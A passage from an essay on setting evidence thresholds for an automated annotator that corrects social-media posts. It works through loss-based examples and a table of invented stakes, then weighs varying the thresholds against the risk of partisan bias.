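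Suppose a false correction does 4 units of harm (C_F = 4), all of it to readers' beliefs. The annotator discovers and withdraws half of its false corrections, and the withdrawals reach 80% of the people who saw the corrections. For those readers, a withdrawal undoes 70% of the harm, roughly the drop in belief that the CBC's retraction achieved. Withdrawal then removes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28% of the harm, so C_F falls to 2.88 and the threshold falls from 80% to 74%. If withdrawals reached only 2.4% of readers, the share who knew about the *Times* retraction, the threshold would stay at almost exactly 80%.

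An annotator can justify correcting people on slightly weaker evidence only if it looks for its mistakes and tells the people it misled. It can lower its standard of evidence less when much of the harm from a false correction falls on the author, who may have had a day of abuse before the annotator finds the mistake.

### Should the thresholds depend on the stakes?

Chow's rule still works when the losses differ from post to post. Qian calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system must be able to change it as the stakes rise. The table illustrates this with invented losses, keeping the loss for the third action at 0.3.

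| Post | C_F | C_M | Silent below | Correct above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post | 4 | 1 | 30% | 92.5% |
| Possibly dangerous medical advice | 4 | 4 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Correction would accuse a named person of faking evidence | 12 | 1 | 30% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary post with ten times the audience | 40 | 10 | 3% | 99.25% |

The lower threshold depends only on C_M and the upper one only on C_F. The danger of a false medical claim therefore justifies checking it on weaker evidence, but not correcting it on weaker evidence. But if checking took long enough to raise *r* to 1.5 for the medical post, the band would shrink to between 37.5% and 62.5%, and the annotator should correct that post on much weaker evidence than an ordinary one.

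The last row assumes that *r* is mostly a reviewer's time, which doesn't depend on how many people see the post. Human reviewers should therefore concentrate on posts with large audiences. In the earlier example, obscure posts needed stronger evidence because the harm to the author was fixed, whereas here the harm from both errors grows in proportion to the audience.

A false correction or a missed error can do more harm when a named person is involved. If a correction would imply that the author faked a photograph, a mistake could damage an innocent person's reputation. If a post falsely accuses somebody of a crime, silence leaves that person without a defence. Designers have to ask who would suffer from each error. A rule that demands more evidence whenever a post names someone would wrongly favour silence in the second case.

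The main objection to varying the threshold is that it invites charges of bias. Whoever decides which subjects are dangerous can choose the ones their opponents talk about most. Even rules made in good faith can affect one party more than another if its politicians have larger audiences or post more about health. A single threshold for everyone is easier to explain and harder to manipulate.

Accusations of bias may do less damage to corrections than platforms fear. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 216 people and found that warnings from partisan fact-checkers can still work. But a correction that persuades readers can still be unfair to the person corrected.

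Reach is the easiest factor to defend because anyone can check a view count, while "possible harm" depends heavily on the designers' judgement. The designers could reduce this problem by publishing the categories and their weights before an election, instead of adjusting them during one, and by reporting false corrections separately for each party. Varying only the lower threshold by subject would also help. A biased list of dangerous topics would then send more of one side's posts to reviewers, but it wouldn't let the annotator correct that side on weaker evidence.
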